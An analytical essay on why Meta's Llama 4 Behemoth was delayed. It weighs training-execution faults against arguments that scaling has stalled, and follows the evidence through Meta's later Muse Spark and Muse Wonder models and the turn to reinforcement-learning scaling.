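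Patel and colleagues also believe that Meta lacked the tests to discover that chunked attention would hamper a reasoning model. The two long-context results in Meta's announcement are consistent with this. In one test, Scout had to find a sentence hidden in a long text, and the other measured its loss over 10 million tokens of code. A model can do well on both without combining facts from distant parts of a document. Scout and Maverick later did poorly on questions about long stories, which do require this. Meta may have run harder tests in private, but if so, it released the models anyway.

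SemiAnalysis compares Meta's run with GPT-4.5's to show that such mistakes are easy to make. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI tested its training experiments on its internal code, which it assumed the model had never seen. The model seemed to be getting better at handling unfamiliar material. Partway through the run, OpenAI discovered that employees had copied parts of that code from public sources, so the model had memorised them. Either company's problem could be mistaken for an effect of scale, though OpenAI's made scaling look better than it was, whereas Meta's alleged faults would have made it look worse.

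### Whether the faults could explain the result

Scale could still have been helping while these faults hid the benefit. The scaling law predicted only a small gain over Llama 3.1 405B. Under the original Chinchilla formula, that gain disappears if a third of Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens were duplicates that added nothing to its training. Real duplicates have a little value, and nobody outside Meta knows how many there were, but a moderate problem with the data could have cancelled most of the gain.

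No one has published a measurement of how much any of the four faults harmed Behemoth's performance. Measuring this directly would take another full training run for each fault, with that fault removed. Ablations on smaller models would take less compute, but researchers would have to assume that the effect stays the same at full size. Meta's existing records may not be enough to separate the faults' effects either, because a change of routing and a change of data in the same run both affect the loss. Meta later rebuilt its training method, but it changed many things at once.

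The faults should have produced different symptoms. Chunked attention would lower scores only on long texts, while poor data would lower them on almost every task. But the press reports described no tests, so they give no basis for choosing between the explanations.

Hindsight is another reason for caution, because any unusual design choice looks like a cause once a model has failed. Some of these choices were not especially unusual. Expert choice had performed well in published tests, and SemiAnalysis itself calls the mid-run switch normal. Patel and colleagues also suggest that distillation let Scout and Maverick avoid some of Behemoth's flawed design. The two models may have avoided the routing flaws, but their released code shows that both kept chunked attention.

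Execution failure and scale may also overlap as explanations. Dwarkesh's notes come from a conversation with someone who expected new bugs at each new level of scale and warned that small errors build up when a team combines many improvements. If so, larger runs are more likely to go wrong even when the scaling law holds, and a company has to weigh that risk when deciding whether to train a bigger model.

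## How commentators read the delay, and what later models showed

SemiAnalysis blamed faults in one training run, while other commentators drew conclusions about the whole industry. Some argued that scale had stopped helping, others that it had stopped helping only for models without training in reasoning. Gary Marcus and Andriy Burkov gave two of the best-known verdicts in April 2025, before the Journal reported the delay. They were responding to Scout and Maverick and to Meta's description of Behemoth. Meta has since built several models with a new method, so parts of each argument can now be checked.

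### The argument that scale is running out

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University told the Journal in May 2025 that "the progress is quite small across all the labs, all the models". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), experts also told the newspaper that further advances would probably come more slowly and cost more. Slashdot's *Meta Delays 'Behemoth' AI Model Release* quotes Axios, which called the delay another sign that the strategy of making everything bigger "could be hitting a wall".

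Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had gone further a month earlier. In *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, he wrote that Meta had tested the hypothesis that the size of a model and its data determine how well it performs, and that the experiment had failed. OpenAI had tried to build GPT-5 and had to call the result GPT-4.5, he said, and xAI, Google and Anthropic had also failed to reach GPT-5 level. He had already argued in an essay for Fortune (2025) that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might not hold forever. He added that they describe how well models predict words, which he considers far short of comprehension.

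This argument is persuasive because it involves several companies. A bug can ruin one training run, but five teams with different staff and code are unlikely to have unrelated accidents at about the same time. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* added two more setbacks: OpenAI originally planned GPT-5 for mid-2024, and Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

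A shared cause doesn't have to be a breakdown of the scaling law, though. The law itself predicts shrinking gains, which would disappoint every company that expected another leap. "GPT-5 level" also has no definition, so a model that misses it may still have matched its developer's forecast, as OpenAI said GPT-4.5 did. And Behemoth doesn't fit well in the list, because it took only about 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. A limit that appeared in much larger models would not yet have affected it.

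The analyst Holger Mueller was less certain than Marcus. He told SiliconANGLE that the delay might be due to a shortage of data, although Meta had plenty, or to a limit of the transformer, the network design that nearly all these models use. He also mentioned the management changes at Meta.

### The argument that size needs reasoning

On the day Meta released Llama 4, Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, concluded that "Model and data size scaling are over." He wrote that 30 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters had not made a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models (quoted in Marcus, 2025, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*).

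In a second passage, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Burkov makes the narrower claim that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 showed that greater size no longer helps unless developers also use reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. He thought this training was also limited, because it works only where the model's answers can be scored. Until recently that had meant mathematics, logic and code, but it was starting to include factual questions that require several searches.

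OpenAI's published mathematics scores support part of this, since its small reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by about 50 percentage points on AIME. The Decoder likewise suggested in May that Meta had missed the industry's move to models that combine quick answers with reasoning.

But a large ordinary model and a small reasoning model differ in both size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. That requires models of different sizes with similar training. The nearest available pair is GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored about four times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, so "no longer provides benefits" is too strong, even if some of that gain came from better data or post-training.

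Burkov's figure of 2 trillion parameters refers to Behemoth, which nobody outside Meta had used. The models that disappointed people that weekend had at most 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active. His evidence does support the claim that, in early 2025, a developer with a fixed budget could improve a model's mathematics more by adding reasoning training than by adding parameters.

### Execution failure, or too little compute

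SemiAnalysis attributed the failure to poor data, badly managed experiments and two design choices. Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a similar conclusion in April, in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, from the public tests alone. He rejected the idea that scaling was over. In his view, a company that executes badly can't rescue a model by making it bigger, and probably gains less from size than a competent company would.

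In a comment on the same post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, compared the compute used for Llama 4 with that of rival models. Meta had promised a training run on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPUs then in general use, which could have produced a model trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov estimated that GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used about that much compute or a little more. Behemoth used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth as much. Nesov inferred that Meta had cancelled the large run and postponed a model of that scale to Llama 5. Nesov also found Maverick's mediocre results unsurprising, because it used about half the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and a hundredth of that used by the newest leading models.

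Nesov also checked whether Behemoth's size and training data were well balanced. For Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio had been about 40 training tokens per parameter. Nesov assumed that a network as sparse as Behemoth needs three times as much data per active parameter, which puts its best ratio at about 120. Behemoth's actual ratio was 104, based on 30 trillion tokens and 288 billion active parameters. By this estimate, Behemoth was a well-proportioned model from a modest training run, rather than a medium-sized model trained on extra data to make it cheap to run.

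Unlike Mowshowitz's argument, Nesov's implies that Behemoth could disappoint users even if Meta made no mistakes during training. Execution failure can explain almost any bad model after the fact, so that explanation needs separate evidence that Meta's method was poor.

### Avocado

Meta's next large project, a model codenamed Avocado, was also delayed. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that it would not appear until May at the earliest, instead of mid-March. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, which cites the newspaper, Avocado did better than Meta's previous model and Gemini 2.5 in internal tests. It trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, and could not match Gemini 3.0. Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini for a while.

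In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus counted this as a second failed experiment. He cited it alongside Elon Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding from its foundations.

Neither case is good evidence against scale. Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark on 8 April, earlier than the Times had expected. Quartz (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that executives described the model as optimised for speed rather than scale. Meta called it "small and fast by design". A small model that loses to Gemini 3.0 can't show that large models have stopped improving. Musk's remark describes an execution failure.

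Marcus's title makes a weaker claim than his posts of April 2025, and it is easier to defend. If a company can spend billions on compute and still fail because it built the model badly, then scale is not all it needs. Mowshowitz would agree with that, but he and Marcus disagree about whether more scale still helps a company that does everything else well.

### Muse Spark and the tenfold saving

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs and Meta's first reasoning model. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Maverick had scored 67% a year earlier. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 92.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its index, just behind the same three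 models. Muse Spark was weaker on tasks that require acting on its own over many steps.

These scores show that Meta had recovered much of the lost ground, but they combine the effects of pretraining and reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports a result for pretraining alone. Over nine months, Meta's researchers had changed the network's design, the optimisation and the data selection. They trained a series of small models this way and fitted a scaling law to the results to estimate the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The new method matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

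The Chinchilla formula helps to explain what such a saving means. When a developer balances size and data as well as possible, the formula reduces to

L = E + K / C^0.15

where C is training compute and K depends on the method. The exponent comes from the two original ones: 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15. A better method might lower K, which shifts the whole curve so that each level of loss needs less compute. Or it might raise the exponent, which makes every further increase in compute more valuable. A saving measured at one level of performance doesn't reveal which of these happened.

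Suppose that only K changed, and that at a given amount of compute the old method leaves an avoidable loss (the part above E) of 0.100 and the new method leaves 0.070. Quadrupling the compute then lowers the old method's avoidable loss by 0.019 and the new method's by 0.013. The new method is better at both sizes, but it gains less in absolute terms from scaling up. Meta's result is therefore strong evidence that the Llama 4 method wasted compute, but it is only weak evidence about the returns to size.

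Part of the tenfold saving could come from a better ratio of training tokens to parameters. Meta trained Maverick on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, far more than the compute-optimal ratio, to make it cheaper to run. But by the Chinchilla formula, treating Maverick as a dense network, a better ratio would have saved only about 40% of its training compute, so most of the difference must have another source. Maverick was also distilled from Behemoth, and its compute figure does not include Behemoth's.

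It would be fairer to judge the Llama 4 team's method against what others could do in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 used about twice Maverick's compute, and its latest version at the time scored only slightly higher than Maverick on Artificial Analysis's index. By this measure, the gap in efficiency was less than tenfold, though the index also reflects post-training. Some of Muse Spark's advantage probably comes from a year of general progress, which no team could have used in 2025.

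Kahn reports that Meta used Muse Spark to check its design and training method before building larger models in the same family, an approach Meta calls a scaling ladder. This new approach does address one of the faults SemiAnalysis described, the shortage of proper ablations.

### A smaller model and a larger one

Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count at launch, as *Life After Llama* notes. On 15 October 2026, it released the weights of a version with additional safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active.

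Behemoth had nearly two and a half times as many total parameters as Muse Spark Open and almost seven times as many active ones. Training Muse Spark Open on the same number of tokens would take about a seventh of Behemoth's pretraining compute. Meta would have had to train Muse Spark Open on about 200 trillion tokens to match Behemoth's compute, so it almost certainly used less for Muse Spark Open.

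A much smaller model thus succeeded where Behemoth had failed, so it is hard to argue that Behemoth failed because it was too small. Improvements in method, including reasoning training, outweighed a large reduction in size. We can't tell from this comparison how good a model of Behemoth's size would be if Meta trained it with the new method.

Muse Wonder comes closer to answering that. Meta released it on 12 October 2026 with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and said that both have larger base models than Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on two groups of tasks, one representing those Meta focused on in post-training and the other containing tasks it did not target.

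They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted its scores on targeted and untargeted tasks against each other. As an invented example, suppose Muse Spark 1.3 scores 50 on targeted tasks and 40 on untargeted ones at low effort, and 60 and 46 at high effort. A line through these points predicts an untargeted score of 52 for a model that scores 70 on targeted tasks. If Muse Wonder Full scores 70 and 57, its untargeted score is five points above the line.

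Muse Wonder Full landed above the line, doing better on unfamiliar tasks than its targeted score would predict, although both models gained on those tasks at a similar rate as they reasoned for longer. Meta attributes the difference to "larger, stronger base models", whose gains from post-training carry over more widely. This is the most direct evidence from Meta that a better base model still helps, and it concerns an ability that common benchmarks can miss. General progress over time can explain little of the difference, because Mixpeek, a company that catalogues models, dates Muse Spark 1.3 to 2 September.

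The models differed in more than size, however. "Stronger" may refer to better data or design as well as more parameters, and Meta says the release builds on work in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It trained the Wonder models on diverse, long-running tasks, and that variety could itself improve results on unfamiliar ones. A model appears above the line either if it is unusually good at untargeted tasks or if its developers did less to raise its targeted scores. Comparing two finished products can't separate these effects. To isolate size, Meta would have to give the same post-training to base models that differ only in scale.

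### Evidence from Google, and the case for reinforcement learning

Avocado's results fell between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote on X that the team had improved both pretraining and post-training. He rejected the popular belief that scaling was over and said the step from 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any the team had seen. Marcus therefore treated a gap that Google had attributed partly to better pretraining as evidence against scaling. But Vinyals did not say how much of the improvement came from size, and a better method could have produced it, as happened at Meta.

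In May 2026, Vinyals said that language models had absorbed nearly all the knowledge people have written down, according to the summary in ifeng's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview. In the Chinchilla formula, a fixed supply of text would fix the data penalty, and even an infinitely large network could not reduce it. This limit explains why scale might be running out better than a list of disappointing models does. Vinyals thinks images and video still hold much other knowledge, and that AI has yet to learn from them as successfully as it has from text.

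SemiAnalysis, which had blamed Behemoth's failure on execution, now puts most weight on scaling reinforcement learning. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, July 2026) calls it "the most important scaling law for improving AI capabilities today". In this kind of training, developers give a model a whole task, such as fixing a bug, along with the tools to do it and a way to check the result. Leading labs pay $5,000 or more for one good programming task, and Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to making tasks full-time. Kan and colleagues also point out that Muse Spark trailed two open Chinese models on most benchmarks, despite its efficient pretraining.

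This supports the narrower version of Burkov's argument, though the limit he saw has loosened. For tasks with no single correct answer, developers now write a list of criteria, and a person or another model grades the work against those criteria. Kan and colleagues quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who argued in 2025 that existing algorithms could already automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right data.

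Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns too. In Meta's tests of Muse Spark, the success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Each doubling of the steps therefore added about the same number of percentage points but took twice as much compute as the doubling before. If diminishing returns meant that a method had hit a wall, reinforcement learning would have hit one as well.

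Pretraining still matters even when reinforcement learning succeeds. Kan and colleagues explain that a model learns nothing from a task so hard that it never earns a reward. A stronger base model should occasionally succeed at harder tasks, giving reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. If so, some of the value of better pretraining appears only after post-training, and a lab that judged a base model by its test scores before then would underestimate it.

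In an interview on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. This help can improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Google's recent gains can't be credited to larger models alone.
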